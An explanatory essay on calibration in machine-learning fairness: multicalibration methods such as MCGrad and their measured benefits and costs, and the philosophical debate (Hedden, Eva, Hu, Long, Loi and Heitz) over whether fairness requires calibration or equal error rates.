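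Each round starts from the previous round's scores. The method stops when another round would increase the error on held-out data, and if the first round doesn't help, it keeps the original scores. It also prevents trees from setting a score close to zero when a branch contains only a few low-scoring posts that all happen to be harmless. To do this, it requires the sum of s × (1 − s) over the posts in each branch to be at least 20, where s is a post's score. A branch needs 80 posts if they all score 0.5, but about 2,000 if they all score 0.01.

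The researchers compared methods on 11 public data sets, starting from logistic regression. The table gives the average reduction in multicalibration error, which measures the strongest statistical evidence of miscalibration in any group.

| Method | Many automatically generated groups | A few groups chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56% | 54% |
| An earlier method using boosted trees | 12% | 51% |
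| The original loop | 1% | 36% |
| Isotonic regression, one map for everyone | 10% | 16% |

MCGrad's main advantage is therefore for groups that nobody specified. It is also much faster, taking about 20 microseconds per prediction with 1,000 groups, compared with about 5,000 for the original loop.

Meta's models make more than a million predictions per second with the method. In live tests on 27 models, it significantly outperformed Platt scaling on 24. In a separate comparison of 120 models, it reduced expected calibration error for 86% of them, with a median reduction of 54%.

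These production results pool all users and don't report calibration for each group. They show that the method is practical and usually improves predictions, but the evidence that it helps particular groups comes from the public data sets.

Barlow and Titherington (2026), in *Beyond average*, make a stronger claim than the production data support when they write that MCGrad is guaranteed not to harm the original model. Calibration error rose by about 8% or more for a tenth of the 120 models, and by about 26% or more for a tenth of a later set of 65. The researchers examined some of the worst results and attributed most of them to mistakes by engineers, such as training and testing on different populations. They acknowledge that the method can make predictions worse when the data change after training.

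Early theoretical guarantees for this approach applied to an average over groups, so one group could still have a large error. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, 2026) proves a guarantee for every group in a collection. The guarantee requires models, such as trees, that can limit a correction to one group and one score range, and it applies after rounding the final scores. If the models can only shift a whole group's scores, the guarantee covers only the group's average, which is roughly group mean calibration.

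### When the extra step is unnecessary

Hansen and colleagues ran multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times on tabular data, with 10 to 20 groups in each data set. For models that were already well calibrated overall, such as simple neural networks and logistic regression, the algorithms rarely improved calibration in the worst group. An exception was a set of mortgage applications, where the worst group's error fell by 3 to 7 points.

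The algorithms helped badly calibrated models much more than well-calibrated ones, but so did simpler methods. On the medical survey, the original loop cut naive Bayes's error in the worst group from 54 points to 12. Isotonic regression, which applies the same map to everyone, cut it to 13.

The extra step helped more with images and text, where the original loop improved the worst group's calibration in five of six experiments. But on a set of online comments, the loop reduced the worst group's error from 6.0 points to 4.3, while isotonic regression reduced it to 3.2.

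Meta's researchers dispute the conclusion that isotonic regression is often good enough. The disagreement may arise partly because the two groups measured error differently. Hansen and colleagues measured the size of the worst group's error, while Meta's measure also rises with the amount of evidence for an error. Some of Meta's data sets had more than three million records, enough to detect small errors that hardly affect decisions. A sensible approach is to try one calibration map for everyone first, and add a multicalibration algorithm only if it reduces the errors of important groups on new data.

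### What the repairs cost

All of these methods need labelled data from every group. The classifier's training data may not be suitable, because a neural network is often almost perfectly calibrated on the data it was trained on, which leaves little to correct. But reserving separate data for the repair leaves less for training, which makes the classifier less accurate. For neural networks on the mortgage data, Hansen and colleagues got the best calibration in the worst group by reserving 40% of the data for the repair, but accuracy was highest, by about 2 points, when they reserved 10%.

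The repair fits chance patterns when it has too little data. In theory, halving the error that the original loop tolerates can require 16 times as much data. On the medical survey, the loop lowered a simple neural network's accuracy from 86.4% to 83.5% and raised its expected calibration error in the worst group from 11 points to 12.

Using someone's group to calculate their score can also be illegal. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from adjusting employment test scores by race or sex, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally prevents lenders from considering either when assessing applicants. A separate map for each race would do that. MCGrad doesn't avoid the problem if race is one of its features, and clusters that closely track race could raise similar objections. An organisation that can't use group data to calculate scores can still use it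 to audit them, then look for a lawful feature that explains the errors.

Recalibration can also hide the fault that caused the miscalibration. Suppose the classifier doesn't work in group B's language, so its scores for that group are effectively random. An audit would reveal the problem, because only about 20% of the posts that score 0.9 would be bullying. A separate map would then give every post in group B the same uninformative score, 0.196, and the group would pass the next audit. The team should investigate a large error before correcting it, and keep the original scores so that later auditors can see what the map changed.

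## Does fairness require calibration?

Recalibrating a score takes labelled data and can reduce accuracy, so it matters whether a miscalibrated score wrongs anyone. The impossibility theorems leave that question open.

### People, coins and rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, constructs a plainly fair predictor and checks which criteria it fails. Each person gets a coin at random. The coins have different biases, and each is labeled with its exact chance of landing heads. Each person then enters one of two rooms at random. The predictor predicts who is a "heads person", someone whose coin will land heads on its only toss. It uses the number on each person's coin as their score, and predicts heads if the number is above 0.5.

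The predictor ignores the rooms and uses the only relevant fact, the label on each person's coin, and no other method can be expected to predict as well. Hedden concludes that it isn't unfair to anyone because of their room. Now suppose room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125, while room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If heads come up at exactly the labelled rates, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads. The table compares the rooms on ten common fairness criteria, each of which requires a given figure to be the same for both rooms.

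| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of heads people | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of tails people | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Correct among those predicted heads | 75% | 60% |
| Correct among those predicted tails | 87.5% | 60% |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Wrong predictions | 20% | 40% |
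| People predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The predictor satisfies only one of the eleven criteria Hedden considers, calibration within groups. Among people with the same score in either room, the share whose coins land heads equals that score. The predictor fails the other ten criteria because most coins in room A are easy to predict, while every coin in room B has close to even odds. Unequal base rates can't be the reason, because both rooms have a base rate of 50%.

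A fair predictor meets every condition that is necessary for fairness. So if the coin predictor is fair, none of the ten criteria it violates is necessary. The example doesn't prove that calibration is necessary, because a score that reports the true chances is always calibrated. No such example could count against calibration, or against any weaker condition that follows from it, such as sufficiency. Hedden claims only that calibration is "perhaps" necessary, and accepts that fairness may require no more than sufficiency.

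The example doesn't show that calibration is enough for fairness either. Hedden thinks fairness may also restrict how a predictor works, for instance by banning the use of group membership, and such restrictions could conflict with calibration. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that all the coins in room A have a 10% chance of heads and all those in room B a 30% chance. A predictor can then give calibrated scores only by using the room. Hedden would rather give up the ban than calibration. The case of the bank that scored applicants by postcode alone is a more practical reason to doubt that calibration is enough, since the bank's scores were calibrated for both races.

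One objection is that the example is trivially fair because nobody acts on the predictions. Hedden replies that we could add payments that depend on people's scores and coin tosses, and still nobody would be treated worse because of their room. This seems right, because two people with the same coin would face the same prospects in either room, even if the payments favoured one room overall.

### People are not coins

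A critic may say that we can learn nothing about COMPAS from a story about random coins, because people don't get criminal records or credit histories at random. Past injustice can affect who gets arrested and who can repay a loan.

Hedden answers with a second version that uses real borrowers, whose circumstances may be the result of injustice, and a perfectly calibrated prediction of who will default. The borrowers are assigned to the two rooms at random. The predictor can again fail all ten criteria, but it still isn't unfair to anyone on the basis of their room. An unjust history therefore doesn't by itself make unequal error rates unfair.

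But both versions assign people to groups at random. A borrower's room doesn't explain their poor credit history, whereas their race might. A critic can therefore defend the narrower principle that error rates must be equal between groups when membership shapes people's lives, and no example with random rooms can refute it. This reply limits Hedden's argument but doesn't defeat it, because the critic still has to explain why the unfairness lies in the predictor rather than in the society that produced the difference.

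Hedden prefers to address such injustice outside the algorithm. He compares the problem to congestion charges, which burden poorer drivers more. The best response may be to keep the charge and cut poorer people's taxes. Hedden admits that such remedies are often politically impossible, and that there is sometimes good reason to change or abandon an algorithm that is fair in itself. *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023) gives machine learning engineers more responsibility. It argues that predictive models have their own standard of justice, separate from the standards for decisions, and that engineers are responsible for meeting it.

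Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, object for a different reason. We can learn a coin's bias by tossing it many times, but a court can't release the same defendant repeatedly, so it has to rely on what similar people did. They argue that judging people this way is wrong unless something outweighs it, because people have a claim to be treated as individuals. For example, an insurer that bases a driver's premium on other people's accidents makes the driver pay for behaviour that isn't theirs. If such predictions need a special justification, part of it might be that the harm from errors is proportionate across groups, which might mean equal error rates.

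This is compatible with requiring equal error rates but isn't yet an argument for it, and Viganò and colleagues don't claim to know which criterion is right. Hedden's second version also weakens the objection. Even if a prediction of default is based entirely on other borrowers' records, assigning people to rooms at random gives nobody in one room a complaint that people in the other lack. If it is wrong to judge people by others' behaviour, using the predictor wrongs everyone in both rooms.

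### Base-rate tracking

Another way to challenge calibration is to propose a rival that also passes the coin test. In 2022 the philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed *base-rate tracking*, which requires the average score to differ from the base rate by the same amount in every group:

average score in A − base rate in A = average score in B − base rate in B.

Base rate tracking requires a predictor to treat groups differently only to the extent that their base rates differ. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, show that calibration implies this condition but not the reverse. In their example, two groups have base rates of 2/3 and 1/3, and everyone in them scores 5/6 and 1/2 respectively. Every score is 1/6 above the group's base rate, so the predictor tracks base rates without being calibrated. Group mean calibration is stricter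 than base rate tracking because it requires each group's average score to equal its base rate.

Hedden's coin predictor also satisfies base-rate tracking, so the coin example can't show whether fairness requires calibration or only this weaker condition. Eva argues that fairness doesn't require calibration, using a case reproduced in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu 2024). In this case, an algorithm scores four equally large groups of drivers by credit rating alone.

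| Drivers | Score | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 5% | 3.75% |
| Young, bad credit | 10% | 3.75% |
| Old, good credit | 5% | 2.5% |
| Old, bad credit | 10% | 5% |

Among drivers given a risk score of 5%, the old are safer than the young, so the score disadvantages the old, while a score of 10% disadvantages the young. Both age groups have an average score of 7.5% and an actual risk of 3.75%. Eva concludes that the errors offset each other and the algorithm favours neither group.

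Whether the miscalibrations offset each other depends on how an insurer uses the scores. If premiums are proportional to the score, young and old drivers pay the same in total and have the same number of accidents. But if the insurer refuses everyone who scores 10%, it turns away young drivers whose risk is 3.75% and old drivers whose risk is 5%. It also turns away half of the young drivers although they are no riskier than the half it insures. The young drivers it refuses don't benefit from the leniency towards those who score 5%. Hu adds that offsetting is little comfort even to an old driver with good credit, who is treated too harshly compared with a young one. Eva's case therefore shows at most that miscalibration is acceptable for some uses of a score.

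Fairness probably doesn't always require base-rate tracking either. Suppose both groups on the invented platform have the inflated scores described earlier, so that a post that scores 0.6 has a 45% chance of being bullying in either group. The average score is 9 points above the base rate in group A and 6.9 points above it in group B, so the platform fails Eva's test. It also fails a variant Eva suggested, which uses ratios instead of differences, because the ratios are 1.36 and 1.54. Yet posts with the same score carry the same risk in both groups, so it is hard to see which group the platform treats worse.

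Base-rate tracking is also too weak to be the only test because, like group mean calibration, it misses errors that cancel within a group. Eva claims only that it is necessary, and it can warn of something that sufficiency misses. *Reevaluating COMPAS* measures departures from base-rate tracking in four ways and finds that COMPAS departs from it significantly, despite roughly satisfying sufficiency.

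Replacing calibration with base-rate tracking wouldn't allow equal error rates, because base-rate tracking conflicts with them in all but trivial cases, as Stewart and colleagues prove. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart 2024) has since proposed a condition called Spanning, which calibration also implies but which avoids this conflict. Spanning would also pass the coin test.

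### What a score means for one person

The coin example can't prove that calibration is necessary, so Hedden also gives a direct reason to think it is. If a score of 0.8 corresponded to different risks in different groups, the same score would be different evidence for members of each group. This seems to amount to treating people differently because of their group. Others make the same point by saying calibrated scores "mean the same thing" for everyone.

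Hu thinks this argument confuses facts about groups with facts about individuals. In one example, Emily is a 20-year-old white woman with a score of 8 out of 10. The algorithm is calibrated by race and by age, so 80% of white people and 80% of 20-year-olds with her score have the predicted outcome. But only 67.5% of women and 70% of 20-year-old white women with that score have it. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between such figures the *reference class problem*. We can use calibration by race to interpret Emily's score only if her race is the right basis for estimating her risk, and in that case learning her age or sex should not change the estimate. No imperfect predictor can be calibrated for every group someone belongs to.

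A defender can reply that calibration was only ever a claim about averages. Hu answers that averages offer little to the person the algorithm scores, and that a claim only about averages loses most of its moral appeal.

Hu is right that calibration by race can't guarantee Emily an accurate score. But an institution has a reason to act when a score isn't calibrated by race. If it knows that the same score means a higher risk for one race than for another, it is making an error that it could correct and that disadvantages one race. Hu's objection therefore counts more against the claim that passing the test makes a score fair than against the claim that failing it is a bad sign. Hu allows that calibration may still be useful as a diagnostic.

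### The wrong threshold

Long gives a better reason to require calibration, based on how institutions use scores. Applying one threshold to scores that overstate one group's risk has the same effect as openly setting a stricter threshold for that group. In the earlier pretrial detention example, judges unnecessarily detain 20% of white defendants who score 8 and 40% of Black defendants with the same score.

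Long considers this unfair because any decision based on a prediction exposes people to the risk of a mistake, and a fair procedure gives that risk its proper weight. Here the procedure gives less weight to mistakes that harm Black defendants, even if nobody intended it to.

If the same threshold is right for every group and judges take scores at face value, fairness requires calibration at that threshold, though not at every other score. A judge who knows that the scores are too high for one group can correct for this.

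On this account, calibration isn't enough to make a procedure fair. A calibrated procedure may be so inaccurate that it exposes everyone to more risk than necessary, or someone may have chosen it because it harms a particular group.

Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, asks why algorithms should have to be calibrated when we don't think a lack of calibration makes ordinary hiring unfairly biased. One possible answer is that interviewers rarely state probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. But suppose interviewers consistently underestimated women and rejected some who were more promising than the men they hired. Most people would call that unfair, and it is the same double standard that Long describes.

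### A film recommendation and a judge

Loi and Heitz (2022) argue in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* that whether fairness requires calibration depends on the decision. They take unfairness to mean wrongful discrimination, which is treating someone worse because of their social group, where that kind of treatment leaves members of the group worse off than others.

In their first case, a recommendation system tells Ann and Bob how likely they are to enjoy a film. A film they like is worth 1, a film they dislike costs them 1, and staying away is worth 0. If the chance of enjoying a film is p, watching it is worth

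p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

on average, so they should watch it when p is above 0.5. The scores are calibrated for women but not for men. Bob doesn't know this, so he watches some films he will probably dislike and misses others he would probably enjoy. Men end up worse off because the system gives them less reliable scores, which counts as discrimination.

Equal error rates wouldn't protect Bob. Suppose the system wrongly recommends the same number of films to men and women, but men have a 10% chance of enjoying these films and women have a 40% chance. Each of these films leaves a man worse off by 0.8 on average and a woman by 0.2.

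Bob would lose nothing if every incorrect score were still on the correct side of 0.5. But other men will have different alternatives to watching a film. Someone with a book worth 0.5 to them should watch a film only if p is above 0.75. When many people use the same score with different thresholds, an error anywhere on the scale is likely to mislead some of them.

In the second case, a judge decides whom to release on parole. The only harm Loi and Heitz count is keeping someone in prison who would not have reoffended. The judge starts with calibrated scores and labels each prisoner "high risk" or "low risk", using different thresholds for men and women so that each error rate is the same for both sexes. The labels don't mean the same thing for both sexes, because different shares of the men and women labelled high-risk would reoffend. But men and women who would not have reoffended are equally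 likely to stay in prison, so Loi and Heitz conclude that the judge doesn't discriminate.

The film case is convincing, but the judge case shows less than it seems to. The score the judge starts with is calibrated, and only the label fails the test. Loi and Heitz reply that the label is what affects the prisoners. This is true, but then the case mainly shows that fairness doesn't require equal predictive values, which Hedden's coin case already showed without using different thresholds.

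The result also depends on whether we average over everyone in a group or only over those who wouldn't reoffend. Suppose 40% of men and 20% of women would reoffend, and the judge wrongly holds 10% of those who wouldn't in each group. The judge then wrongly holds 60 of every 1,000 men and 80 of every 1,000 women, so women are worse off if we count everyone. Loi and Heitz acknowledge this in a footnote and point out that equalising the harm across everyone wouldn't require calibrated labels either.

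Loi and Heitz's deeper disagreement with Long is over whether fairness requires comparing people who pose the same risk or the average outcomes for each sex. The judge releases some men while holding women who pose the same risk. Long considers this an unjustified double standard unless the errors do relatively more harm to one sex. Loi and Heitz don't call it discrimination, because neither sex is worse off on average. But a woman held at a risk level at which a man would be released has good reason to agree with Long.

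### Innocent people in different groups

The moral case for equal error rates begins with the people who are harmed by errors and don't deserve it. On ProPublica's figures for COMPAS, if officials detained everyone with a high risk rating, then among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would be almost twice as likely as white defendants to be in jail.

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023) state a principle that explains why this looks wrong: people who are equal in the features that justify unequal treatment should have the same prospects of harm or benefit, whatever their social group. If only future offending can justify detention, people who won't offend are equal in the relevant respect. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, gives another reason to look beyond calibration. Equal predictive accuracy concerns what we should believe about people, but they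 are harmed by how institutions treat them.

Unequal burdens can arise even when nobody intends them. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) describes a "disparate impact of uncertainty", in which equally able applicants are less likely to be accepted if they come from groups with lower average ability, even when the prediction method is neutral on its face. This happens because the decision maker can't tell able applicants apart from others, and removing demographic data doesn't solve the problem.

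Long replies with the example of a teacher who grades two sections of 30 students. In the first section, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In the second, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. In both sections, 80% of the Bs the teacher gives are correct.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Of these, papers that deserved an A | 2 | 4 |
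| A papers that wrongly received a B | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, a student in section 2, deserved an A and got a B. He complains that he was four times as likely to suffer this mistake as a student in section 1 who deserved an A. Long answers that the teacher would have graded the same paper the same way in section 1, so Filbert has no reason to wish he had been there. If being in the other section would have made no difference to him, the unequal rates give him no complaint about how the teacher treats his section, though he can still complain that his own grade is wrong.

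The point is stronger if the teacher grades section 1 more harshly and gives 12 Bs there, 3 of them wrongly. The rate of wrong Bs is still 15% in section 1, compared with 40% in section 2, but Filbert should now be glad to be in section 2.

Equalising the rates can also lead to bad decisions. The teacher would have to raise grades in section 2 or lower them in section 1, although the grading was equally reliable in both. In Long's case of cash payments to people at high risk of rearrest, equal false positive rates would require a higher threshold for Black defendants. White defendants would then get money that Black defendants at the same risk would not.

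Long suspects that the demand for equal rates gets its appeal from situations without uncertainty. Suppose a trip has 120 places and we know that 50 men and 100 women qualify. A fair lottery gives each of them the same 20% chance of being left out. A judge can't run such a lottery among innocent defendants, because the judge doesn't know which defendants are innocent.

These replies work well for Filbert but less well for race, because they depend on the assumption that Filbert would have handed in the same paper in either section. A Black defendant might have had fewer past arrests, and so a lower score, if they had been white and behaved the same way. That defendant has a reason to wish they had belonged to the other group. If the extra arrests reflect biased policing, they may make the score inaccurate, and better calibration against actual offending would remove part of the problem. But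 disadvantage can also raise the true average risk among people with certain features, and then even perfectly calibrated scores will place a heavier burden on innocent people who share those features.

That burden is an injustice if its cause is unjust, but equalising error rates may still be a poor remedy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes comparative complaints, about how someone is treated relative to others, from non-comparative ones. An innocent person in jail has a non-comparative complaint, which would be just as strong if the court jailed innocent people of other races as often. A court could equalise false positive rates by jailing more innocent white defendants, which wouldn't help any Black defendants.

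Long also accepts that a high false positive rate can matter in other ways. Each wrongful detention may do more harm in a community that already suffers many, because families and neighbours have fewer people left to rely on. This would justify a higher threshold for detaining members of that community. Outsiders may treat a high detention rate as evidence that the whole group is dangerous, which adds to the harm of each mistake. Neither reason requires equal false positive rates, since the right threshold depends on how much harm the errors do.
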